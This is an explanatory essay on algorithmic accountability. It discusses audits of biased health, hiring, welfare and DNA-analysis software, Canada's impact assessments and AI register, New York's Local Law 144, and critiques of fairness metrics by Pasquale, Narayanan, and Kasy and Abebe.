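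Checking the software's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because it predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes. In the terms of the COMPAS dispute, the score was calibrated for cost but not for health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later re-analysis, calls this label bias, which means that the outcome a model learns to predict differs from the one people care about, and the difference is larger for one group than another. COMPAS may have had the same fault, since it used arrests to stand in for crimes.

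Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the hospital automatically put forward. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would rise to 46.5 per cent if Black and white patients qualified at the same level of illness. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* reported that the bias fell by 84 per cent when the researchers retrained the software on patients' health instead of insurance claims.

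To find this, the researchers needed the scores, the insurance claims behind them, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. Outsiders almost never get such records. They could have tested how the software scored invented patients, but they would have had no real illnesses to compare with the scores. The study covered one product at one hospital. The researchers argued that other developers built their tools in much the same way, which is plausible, but a hospital would have to repeat the comparison to know how far its own patients were affected.

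The study did not name the product, but regulators identified it, and within a day of publication New York's financial and health departments wrote to its owner, UnitedHealth. They told the company to prove that the software was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They also called the results "unlawful in New York", according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Obermeyer's team was meanwhile working with the developer to fix the software, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. So the auditors did not need to name the product publicly in this case, perhaps because a regulator with legal powers took an interest at once.

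### Auditing before launch

By the time Obermeyer and colleagues published, hospitals had been using the software for years. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies also audit their own systems before releasing them. The auditors are employees from outside the group that builds the product, and they check it against the company's declared ethical principles. The paper follows two invented projects through the audit's five stages: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens for child abuse.

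In the first stage, scoping, the auditors find out what the product is for and whom it might harm. They write a social impact assessment, and an ethics board with outside experts and people from marginalised groups considers whether the use fits the company's principles. The booth might annoy or exclude some customers, while a mistake by the abuse tool could break up a family or lead to a child's death.

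During mapping, the auditors record who is working on the product and how its parts fit together. They interview engineers and managers, because decisions that look sensible to the teams making them can cause trouble in combination. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The list might include the booth's camera failing to recognise an autistic customer's smile, or the abuse tool raising more false alarms than staff can handle.

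In the next stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents that the project should have produced. If some are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them. The most important are model cards and datasheets. A model card describes a model's purpose, how its developers built and tested it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes where a data set came from and what is in it. The booth's model card includes a warning that a smile does not prove somebody is happy. According to its datasheet, 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. If Microsoft had published a model card in 2017 with error rates by sex and skin type, its customers could have learned of the gap, provided Microsoft had tested enough darker-skinned women to notice it.

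In testing, the auditors try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks on their list. They might give the abuse tool a series of family profiles and vary details that correlate with poverty or race to see whether the score changes. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.

In reflection, the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. They then put all the documents in a design history file, like those US law requires from medical device makers. The booth could go ahead after its developers retrained the model on more varied faces and left the automatic camera off unless the customer chose it. The company might cancel the abuse tool.

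The framework does not specify how good a result has to be. Raji and colleagues ask how close two groups' error rates must be for a product to be acceptable, but say only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Deborah Johnson identified the same lack of shared norms. Both projects are invented, so they explain the procedure but provide no evidence that a real company would cancel a profitable product on its auditors' advice.

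### Access and independence

The best argument for internal audits is that employees can inspect training data and unreleased versions of a model, and can ask colleagues why they made a choice. Bekavac and Mayer compare this with their own audit of X's published code, where their mapping and artifact collection reached 13 dead ends because they could not talk to the engineers or see the hidden settings. Internal audits can also catch problems before release. A developer with access to health records could have compared them with its risk scores before selling the software, and changed the target from cost to health before anyone was harmed.

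Internal auditors work for the organisation they are judging. Raji and colleagues admit that this makes objectivity difficult and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They point out that internal audits have helped to control risk in aviation and pharmaceuticals, but those industries also have outside regulators. In Bovens's terms, the forum for an internal audit is the company's own management, which decides whether there are consequences and whether to share the findings with anyone else.

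Hiring an outside firm does not necessarily solve this. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and decided what it would cover. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, report that HireVue said it would change its practices, including dropping facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor under contract to the company as internal, even one from another firm. This is sensible because the company can limit what such an auditor looks at and may decide whether to hire it again.

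An auditor without a contract with the company can choose what to investigate and publish the findings, but has less access and is easier to ignore. Companies can also retaliate against auditors by firing insiders, or by suing outsiders and attacking their methods.

### What happened after audits

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and regulators. They found that few audits led to concrete changes such as a redesign, a recall or a ban, and that academics rarely followed their findings with demands. Among academic studies of products and models, about a third of the abstracts mentioned bias, while 14 per cent mentioned accountability.

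Journalists had the most impact of any group. Their investigations helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities. They also helped bring about a settlement in which Facebook agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements. Campaigners and lawyers also won clear results. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, and the British group Foxglove helped reverse the use of an algorithm to grade school-leavers' A levels.

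This ranking of auditors needs some caution, partly because Birhane and colleagues sampled academia and journalism differently. For academia, they searched conference proceedings systematically, so their sample includes many studies that nobody acted on. For journalism, they looked at two prominent newsrooms that specialise in this work, ProPublica and The Markup. If they had sampled every news story about an algorithm, journalists' success rate might have been much lower. Academic audits can also take years to have an effect, as *Gender Shades* did with lawmakers.

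Birhane and colleagues' account of what the successful audits had in common is more useful. These audits usually named a specific system and asked for a specific change, and somebody then took the findings to a court, a regulator or the public. Birhane and colleagues think this matters more than whether the auditor is internal or external, or whether the audit comes before or after launch. Their account also helps explain why ORCAA's report on HireVue had little effect, since critics found it too general to support any particular demand. But a narrow audit encourages companies to fix only the problems it identifies, as happened with facial analysis.

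Later writers have mostly agreed that audits sometimes work. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the £12.7 million fine that the UK's Information Commissioner imposed on TikTok for misusing children's data. This is good evidence about a regulator that can issue fines, but little evidence about audits by people who cannot. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes two cases in which the organisation cooperated. After users complained that Twitter's image-cropping software was biased, the company stopped using it for most previews, published the code and offered prizes to anyone who found further bias. In the Netherlands, the agency that pays student grants had used simple rules since 2012 to decide whom to check for fraud. It gave its data and documents to outside auditors, who found that the rules had a discriminatory effect. The people affected obtained redress.

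The Dutch case is more impressive because the people who had been harmed benefited from the account. Twitter's users got a better product, which required little of the company. Both organisations chose to cooperate, so neither case shows what an audit can do when the organisation refuses. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which reports on the student-grant audit, lists the usual obstacles, including restricted data and disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor and which measure of fairness to use.

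Audit tools address only some of these obstacles. The Dutch auditors used one that searches for groups with unusual outcomes, so they did not have to guess which groups to compare. Birhane and colleagues found that the few academic papers on tools mostly offered standardised calculations. Such tools can help an auditor measure a disparity, but not get the data or make anyone respond to the result.

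A poor audit can be worse than none, because it lets a company say that somebody has checked its product. Critics call this audit-washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines the problem in software that courts rely on to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA, for which an audit can satisfy the published standards without being a good test. Audits required by law have had similar problems. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Srba (2026) found that reports under the EU's Digital Services Act differed greatly in their methods and technical depth.

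Even a good audit goes out of date. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which tests how TikTok shows advertisements to minors, notes that other researchers often cannot reproduce audits of social media and the findings may hold only briefly, although methods are improving. Audits of facial analysis have both problems. By August 2018 the error rates in *Gender Shades* no longer described any of the three products it had tested, and researchers could learn this only by running the test again.

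Repeating an audit requires continuing access, which companies can withdraw. Researchers studying Uber's pay and prices relied on data protection law instead of asking the company for permission. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) explains that people can demand the personal data a company holds about them and pool it for research. This gives outsiders some internal records that other external audits lack, but only about people willing to request and share their data.

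## From 2019: assessments, registers and audits required of governments and employers

The Dutch student-grant agency could have refused to open its files to auditors, but from 2019 several governments began to make scrutiny compulsory. They required impact assessments, which are written forecasts of a system's effects made before or during its use. They also set up public registers of the systems agencies use and ordered employers to commission audits of hiring software.

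### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive covers software that makes a decision about a member of the public or helps an official make one. Before using such software, a department must complete an online questionnaire and publish the results. The May 2026 version of the questionnaire, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk.

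| Subject of the risk questions | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| The project | 10 | 22 |
| The system | 9 | 17 |
| The algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| The decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people, the economy and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points may take 15 per cent off its risk score. A final score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum puts the system at Level I (little to no impact), up to 50 per cent at Level II (moderate), up to 75 per cent at Level III (high), and anything above that at Level IV (very high).

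Suppose a department plans to screen applications for a disability benefit and scores 90 of the 169 risk points. That is 53 per cent, or Level III. If it also earns 62 of the 77 points for precautions, its risk score falls to 76.5, which is 45 per cent, or Level II.

The level determines what the department has to do next. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level III system needs approval from the head of the department, and a person must make the final decision. At Level II, the final decision can be automated and the head's approval isn't required. The department in the example could therefore drop these two safeguards because it had documented enough other safeguards.

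The scoring also favors departments that lack information, because a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. If the benefits department could not answer questions worth eight of its 90 points, it would drop to Level II without taking any precautions.

The directive is stronger on trade secrecy, because a department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to test it and to let outside experts examine it. Eric Loomis had no comparable right to have the COMPAS formula tested. But departments answer to another part of the same government. The Secretariat oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks the rules.

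### Visa applicants and Level II

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad, and its assessment rated the system Level II. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared that assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The department had taken precautions. The software sorts applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse applicants, and they do so without seeing the software's analysis. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model and suggested trying more complex ones, but the department kept its simple decision tree because it was easier to explain.

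In the assessment, the department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The applicants' posts described serious effects on their lives. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but officials had already refused them once and she feared a second refusal. Another user reported that officials had refused a friend a transit visa for a four-hour stopover because C$1,500 was not enough. Others compared waiting times, and one noted that the official estimate had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

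These posts are weak evidence about the software. Only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts concerned visitor visas, people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post, and officers, rather than the software, refused applications. The software may still affect waiting times, since it determines which route each application follows. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment does not adequately account for the effects of waiting. The assessment also gave applicants little information. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and the department kept many of its documents on bias testing and data quality private. Applicants could learn that the department had a process for testing bias, but not what the tests had found.

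### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, explain why an assessment can be complete and still miss what people suffer. They distinguish harms, which happen to particular people, from impacts, which are measures used in place of harms. Before a factory opens beside a river, for example, an assessor estimates how polluted the water will be with and without the factory, and the difference is the impact. If a child then falls ill or a family can no longer eat the fish, those are harms, and the assessor may never measure them.

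Some substitute is unavoidable, because nobody can measure an illness that has not happened yet. But whoever chooses the substitute influences which harms a forum hears about. If the immigration department counts wrongful refusals but not months of waiting, software that speeds up easy cases by delaying difficult ones will look harmless.

Metcalf and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which in 2018 hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed international guidelines and listed effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. They noted, for instance, that Facebook might fail to remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants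 never mentioned the refugee crisis in their report. The report may still have done some good, since Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military in response to it and to public pressure.

Facebook was both actor and forum, because it commissioned the assessment and decided what to do about it. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a company in this position may gradually define the law for itself. If a statute requires an "adequate" assessment and the company is the only judge, whatever the company usually does can become the accepted meaning of "adequate". In the worst case, the company ticks a box to say it has made an assessment and discloses none of the contents.

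They want people who might be harmed and experts from several fields to help choose the measures. They also want a forum that can order changes. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes how this could work. Developers would submit their assessments to a public agency. The agency would require them to consult the people affected and fix problems, and it would publish parts of the documents.

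This would tie assessments more closely to actual harms, but it would also make them slower and harder to compare. Canada's points system can score a visa model and a benefits model on the same scale, which helps a small central office decide which to examine first. A long consultation with visa applicants would reveal more about the visa model but would not produce a score to compare with other systems.

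### Canada's public register

An assessment is useful to outsiders only if they know the system exists. Helsinki and Amsterdam were among the first cities to publish registers of their algorithms. Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries.

The register gives an overview of what the government is buying and building that a citizen could hardly have assembled from separate requests for records. Government employees were the intended users of 86 per cent of the systems. About 44 per cent were in development, and 39 per cent were in use. Departments had built 43 per cent themselves and bought 38 per cent from outside vendors, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems.

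The entries contain much less information about how officials use the systems. About a quarter do not list the data the system uses, and few explain how the department trains staff to recognise errors. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, for example, flags high-risk travellers using 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. Its entry hardly explains how officers interpret a flag and does not state whether they must act on it.

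The register also lists only what departments choose to call AI. Since 2018, the immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to condense visa files so that officers can decide applications faster. Lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI, and the register has no entry under that name. The tool affects applicants in the same way whatever the department calls it. A register of all software used in decisions about individuals would have covered Chinook whether or not it counts as AI.

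Das and colleagues also cite a count by the Starling Centre at Western University, which found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4 per cent). Some of the others may not have needed one, because the directive covers only systems in use that help make decisions about members of the public. A translation tool or an unfinished prototype, for example, needs no assessment. Nobody can calculate the compliance rate without knowing how many of the 303 tools the directive covers. A register could solve this by recording whether the directive applies to each system and why.

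New York City's annual list of algorithmic tools has a related weakness, because it relies on city agencies to report their own systems. City & State (2026) reported that the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York State, examined this arrangement in 2026. The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools. That is progress, but the number of tools listed doesn't indicate how many are missing.

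### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help private employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool, or face civil penalties.

The central measure is the impact ratio:

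impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women for interview. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 20 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. That is below 0.80, the regulators' threshold that Sweeney used, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires the employer to publish the ratio.

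With 350 applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.45 to 0.98, so the women's true ratio could be above 0.80. Similarly, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.85 could have a true ratio below 0.80.

The choice of data can also change the result. Suppose the tool selected 36 of 100 men and 10 of 75 women in the first half of the year, then 24 of 100 men and 20 of 75 women in the second. The ratio for the whole year would be the same 0.67, but an audit of the second half alone would show that the tool selected 27 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets employers exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose this. The law also does not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

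An impact ratio does not show whether the tool picks good candidates, since software that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1. The ratio also does not show who saw the job advertisement or what the recruiter did after the tool made its selection. The audit is only required to compare groups by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject nearly everyone over 55 without the audit revealing it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry out these audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) also lists the reliability of employers' data among the problems they met.

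### Missing reports and weak enforcement

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, looked for the reports that employers were supposed to post. According to the summary in Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* (2026), only 5 per cent of 391 employers (about 20) had posted an audit, and 96 per cent of those audits reported impact ratios above 0.80.

The high pass rate is hard to interpret because employers with bad results have a good reason not to publish them. The low publication rate is also ambiguous, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. When job applicants, whom the law was meant to inform, find no report on a company's website, they cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

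New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can investigate compliance with Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate checks on companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one.

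Those 17 possible violations are good evidence that the department was missing problems it could have found, but 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city comply. The city promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner and more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

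### A court rules on SyRI

When a regulator is weak, people can sometimes go to court instead. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, combined records from several public bodies and flagged people for investigation. Civil-society organisations and a trade union federation sued the Dutch state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

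The state had refused to disclose the risk model. The court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation did not balance that aim fairly against people's privacy, partly because neither the court nor the people in the records could check how the system worked. Similar secrecy in the *Loomis* case had led only to written warnings.

The Dutch organisations also chose a more effective target by challenging the legislation. When they won, the state could no longer rely on it against anyone, whereas a victory for Loomis, who had challenged his own sentence, might have helped only him and later defendants. The judgment did not establish whether SyRI was accurate or biased, because the court never saw the evidence it would have needed to decide.

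### Five years of hiring records

Galdón-Clavell, who heads an audit firm, had much better evidence about Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The agency gave her about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each matching one candidate with one vacancy. The agency's staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, enter them into the commercial platform TalentClue, and draw up a shortlist from the results.

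Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the shortlists looked less equal.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Paying over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
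| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women also tended to be matched with lower-paid jobs. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower for women than for men, and it was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce but did not appear in the records. The agency may never have reached them, or somebody may have removed them from the data. An outsider who tested TalentClue with invented candidates could not have discovered any of this.

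Galdón-Clavell argues that the system would have passed a New York-style audit. This is only partly fair, because her comparison uses final hires, while New York's ratio would normally apply to the people a tool selects. At the shortlisting stage, the result would have depended on the year. In 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18 per cent of candidates, with a gap of 6.5 percentage points between men and women. Assuming equal numbers of male and female candidates, the women's ratio was about 0.7. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9 per cent and the gap to 1.3 points, for a ratio of nearly 0.9. An audit done only in 2022 would have made the employer look fair and would not have revealed the earlier gap.

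The records still could not show who or what caused the gaps. They did not include candidates' skills or experience, the search terms staff used, or whether staff had used the available filters for sex and age. TalentClue kept its ranking method secret even from the agency. A contract giving the agency the right to test the software, as Canada's directive requires, would have helped separate the platform's influence from the staff's.

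### Passing the standard for DNA software

Better access helps little if the standard for an audit is too vague. American crime laboratories analyze mixed DNA samples with software that produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed to the sample divided by their probability if the suspect did not. A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed.

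Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it. A 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets out what the test should cover. The test's main purpose is to establish limits, such as the number of contributors beyond which the laboratory should not rely on the software. In at least two federal cases, courts excluded results because the DNA sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

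*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examined five laboratory audits of STRmix, a leading product, and found that all five could count as meeting the standard. None of them used the errors it found to limit the kinds of sample analysts could test with the software.

Some laboratories tested the software without accounting for mistakes by its users. An analyst has to tell STRmix how many people contributed to a sample, which is easy to get wrong. In one audit by New York City's medical examiner, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and this caused some of the software's errors. Laboratories in Maryland and Palm Beach gave the software the correct number instead of an analyst's estimate, so their tests showed how well it performed with information that an analyst would not have in a real case.

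The laboratories also avoided deciding how many errors were too many. Maryland's audit found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it had not defined expected performance beforehand. A New York audit described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado's audit found false negatives and advised analysts to be cautious in similar situations.

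The standard permits all this because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" mistakes about the number of contributors, which they can do without setting a threshold. It also requires "sufficient" studies without specifying a number. Maryland used a single four-person sample to test whether repeated runs gave consistent results, while one of the New York audits used eight.

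The researchers read the standard as generously as possible, and three of the five audits were older than the standard, so the study does not show that laboratories set out to exploit it. Nor does it show that STRmix is unreliable. But a court could mistake compliance for proof of reliability. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court counted the software's compliance with such standards in favour of admitting its results.

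### The law in December 2026

No American federal law requires companies in general to assess their algorithms. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019, would have made large companies assess their systems before using or selling them. Metcalf and colleagues criticised the bill for letting companies decide whether to publish the results. Its sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but none became law. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) described states and cities as working out their own approaches without a broad national law.

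Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies using AI for important decisions, in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, to complete impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Its terms have been disputed ever since, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026.

Federal politicians have meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. A budget bill in 2025 included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal any state's law, but a company has less reason to spend money complying with a law it expects a court to strike down.

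The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, make human oversight possible and monitor how their products perform after sale. They must also register the systems in an EU database and check that they meet the Act's requirements. Suppliers of hiring software carry out this check themselves, so it amounts to a compulsory internal audit. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using many high-risk systems.

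These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that an agreement in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of large platforms.

### Cost and box-ticking

The best argument for compulsory duties is that they give outsiders something to check, even when an organisation does not want to cooperate. The published assessment of Canada's visa software was shallow, but it let researchers compare the department's account with applicants' experiences. The State Comptroller could not have shown that New York City's enforcement was failing if the city had not set a duty to enforce.

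Critics object that the duties cost money and produce paperwork. Both complaints have some force, but fixing one tends to make the other worse. An impact ratio is cheap to calculate for an employer that already records applicants' race and sex, but the employer can easily pass the test without learning much. The Barcelona audit was far more informative, but it needed five years of records, the agency's help and an EU research grant, which a small company could not manage every year. Canada's approach of demanding more for riskier systems is a sensible compromise, provided that departments cannot lower their own risk level by answering "unknown".

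Proposals also differ on how detailed the rules should be. Galdón-Clavell wants regulators to focus on outcomes and let organisations justify their own methods, because a fixed test such as the impact ratio misses too much. The researchers who studied DNA software want standards to specify minimum tests and who must carry them out, because the laboratories had used their freedom to avoid hard questions. These proposals are partly compatible, since a regulator could let an employer choose how to measure fairness but make it state in advance which result would stop it from using the tool.

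## From 2019: the criticism that measuring bias leaves power unexamined

Most of the duties that governments introduced from 2019 did not require anyone to justify using the software. A New York employer, for example, has to publish its hiring tool's impact ratio but does not have to explain why software should screen applicants or who decided what the software looks for. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale thought much of the field also neglected such questions. In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, a 2019 blog post for the LPE Project, he described a "first wave" of researchers and campaigners who try to improve existing systems, and a "second wave" who ask whether anyone should use these systems and, if so, who should govern them.

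### Repairing or refusing facial recognition

Pasquale's main example was facial recognition, which auditors had found to work worse on darker-skinned faces. The best argument for repairing it is that a false match can put an innocent person in jail. *A relationship and not a thing* cites Robert Williams, who sued the Detroit police in 2021 after they arrested him by mistake. If false matches are more common for Black people, they bear more of this risk. Fewer errors would protect them even if a ban takes years or never comes.

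The argument for refusing facial recognition is that it can do harm even when it works. Suppose the police film a march of 5,000 Black and 5,000 white people, and their software correctly names 70 per cent of the Black marchers and 90 per cent of the white ones. The vendor then retrains it until it correctly names 90 per cent of both groups. The software would now pass a test of equal accuracy, and the police would have the names of 4,500 Black marchers instead of 3,500. The retraining may also have reduced false matches. But if the objection was to the police recording who attends protests, the retraining has made things worse for the additional 1,000 Black marchers whose names the police now have.

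In *Odd Numbers*, an earlier essay in Real Life, Pasquale quoted the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who struggled to see why anyone would want facial recognition to work better on Black communities when it was mainly used to surveil them. He thought it might be best to ban the technology, or to license it only for socially useful purposes.

Pasquale considered the two waves largely complementary, because resistance to a technology gives reformers time to improve it. He also expected some clashes. For example, lowering facial recognition's error rates for minorities usually takes more photographs of them, and people who regard the technology as oppressive will oppose collecting those.

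He criticised his own work on the same grounds. In a 2016 talk about Uber, he had discussed how drivers could contest their ratings but played down the questions of how closely a company may monitor its workers and how much of each fare it may keep. Similarly, a loan app could pass a bias test by offering loans equally to men and women, even if it charged them as much as 100 per cent interest a year, as some apps in Kenya did.

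In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan asks a similar question about COMPAS by imagining that ProPublica had found no racial gap. People would still disagree about whether a state may lock someone up for a crime they have not committed, and defendants would still struggle to challenge the score.

Bias audits can even help sell a product that doesn't work. According to Narayanan, vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, one product gave the candidate a much higher score. Software could make that mistake equally often for every group. Employers also use such tools mainly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call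 centres, so poorer people face them more often, which an audit that examines one tool at a time would miss.

### Whose welfare a rule favours

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe express this criticism mathematically. They start with a decision-maker who selects people for their "merit", meaning whatever quality the decision-maker wants, such as productivity in workers. Common fairness tests check whether the decision-maker treats people of equal merit equally, without examining how it defines merit.

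Suppose an employer can tell perfectly which applicants are productive. If it hires only those, its precision is 100 per cent for every group, so it passes the test. It would still pass if one group had far fewer productive applicants because the state had given that group worse schools.

Kasy and Abebe used the Broward County data to show that fairness in this sense can improve while inequality grows. They compared the actual COMPAS scores with two hypothetical sets, one that lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point, and one that predicted new arrests perfectly. They then estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under each set.

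| Scores | Gap in precision | Average jail time, Black defendants | Average jail time, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 12 points | 49 days | 37 days |
| Actual | 4 points | 53 days | 29 days |
| Perfect prediction | 0 points | 66 days | 43 days |

Perfect prediction removes the gap in precision, but the gap in jail time is 23 days, compared with 12 under the adjusted scores. Kasy and Abebe acknowledge that these figures depend on a strong assumption: among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the scores must be unrelated to anything else that affects jail time. The comparison also leaves out any crimes that the extra detention would have prevented, so it can't show which set of scores is best overall.

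To study power, Kasy and Abebe take the rule an organisation already uses and work out how much each person's welfare would have to count for that rule to be the best one. They call these amounts welfare weights. Economists normally work in the opposite direction, choosing the weights first and then looking for the best rule.

Take a hospital programme that gives patients a dedicated nurse, at €4,000 a place. Some patients see their doctors often, and a place would bring each of them a health benefit worth €3,000. Others are just as ill but rarely manage to see a doctor, and each of them would gain €5,000. Rule A gives places to the patients with the highest predicted bills, who are the frequent visitors. Rule B gives them to the rare visitors. Giving someone a place is worthwhile if

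weight × benefit > cost, or weight > cost ÷ benefit

The weight has to exceed 1.33 (4,000 ÷ 3,000) for frequent visitors and 0.80 (4,000 ÷ 5,000) for rare visitors.

| | Weight on frequent visitors | Weight on rare visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A is best if | above 1.33 | below 0.80 |
| Rule B is best if | below 1.33 | above 0.80 |

Someone who weights every patient equally would choose Rule B. Rule A is best only for someone who values a euro of benefit to a frequent visitor more than 1.67 times as much as a euro of benefit to a rare visitor.

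If men and women are equally common in both groups and have similar bills, Rule A would pass a fairness test by sex, because the men and women it selects are equally expensive to treat. The test does not assess whether finding expensive patients is the right goal. The weights show which patients must be valued more to justify that goal.

This method needs an estimate of how much each group would benefit, which is much harder to get than a selection rate. The results also depend on how researchers value those benefits. If they use what patients would pay, poorer patients will seem to gain less because they have less money.

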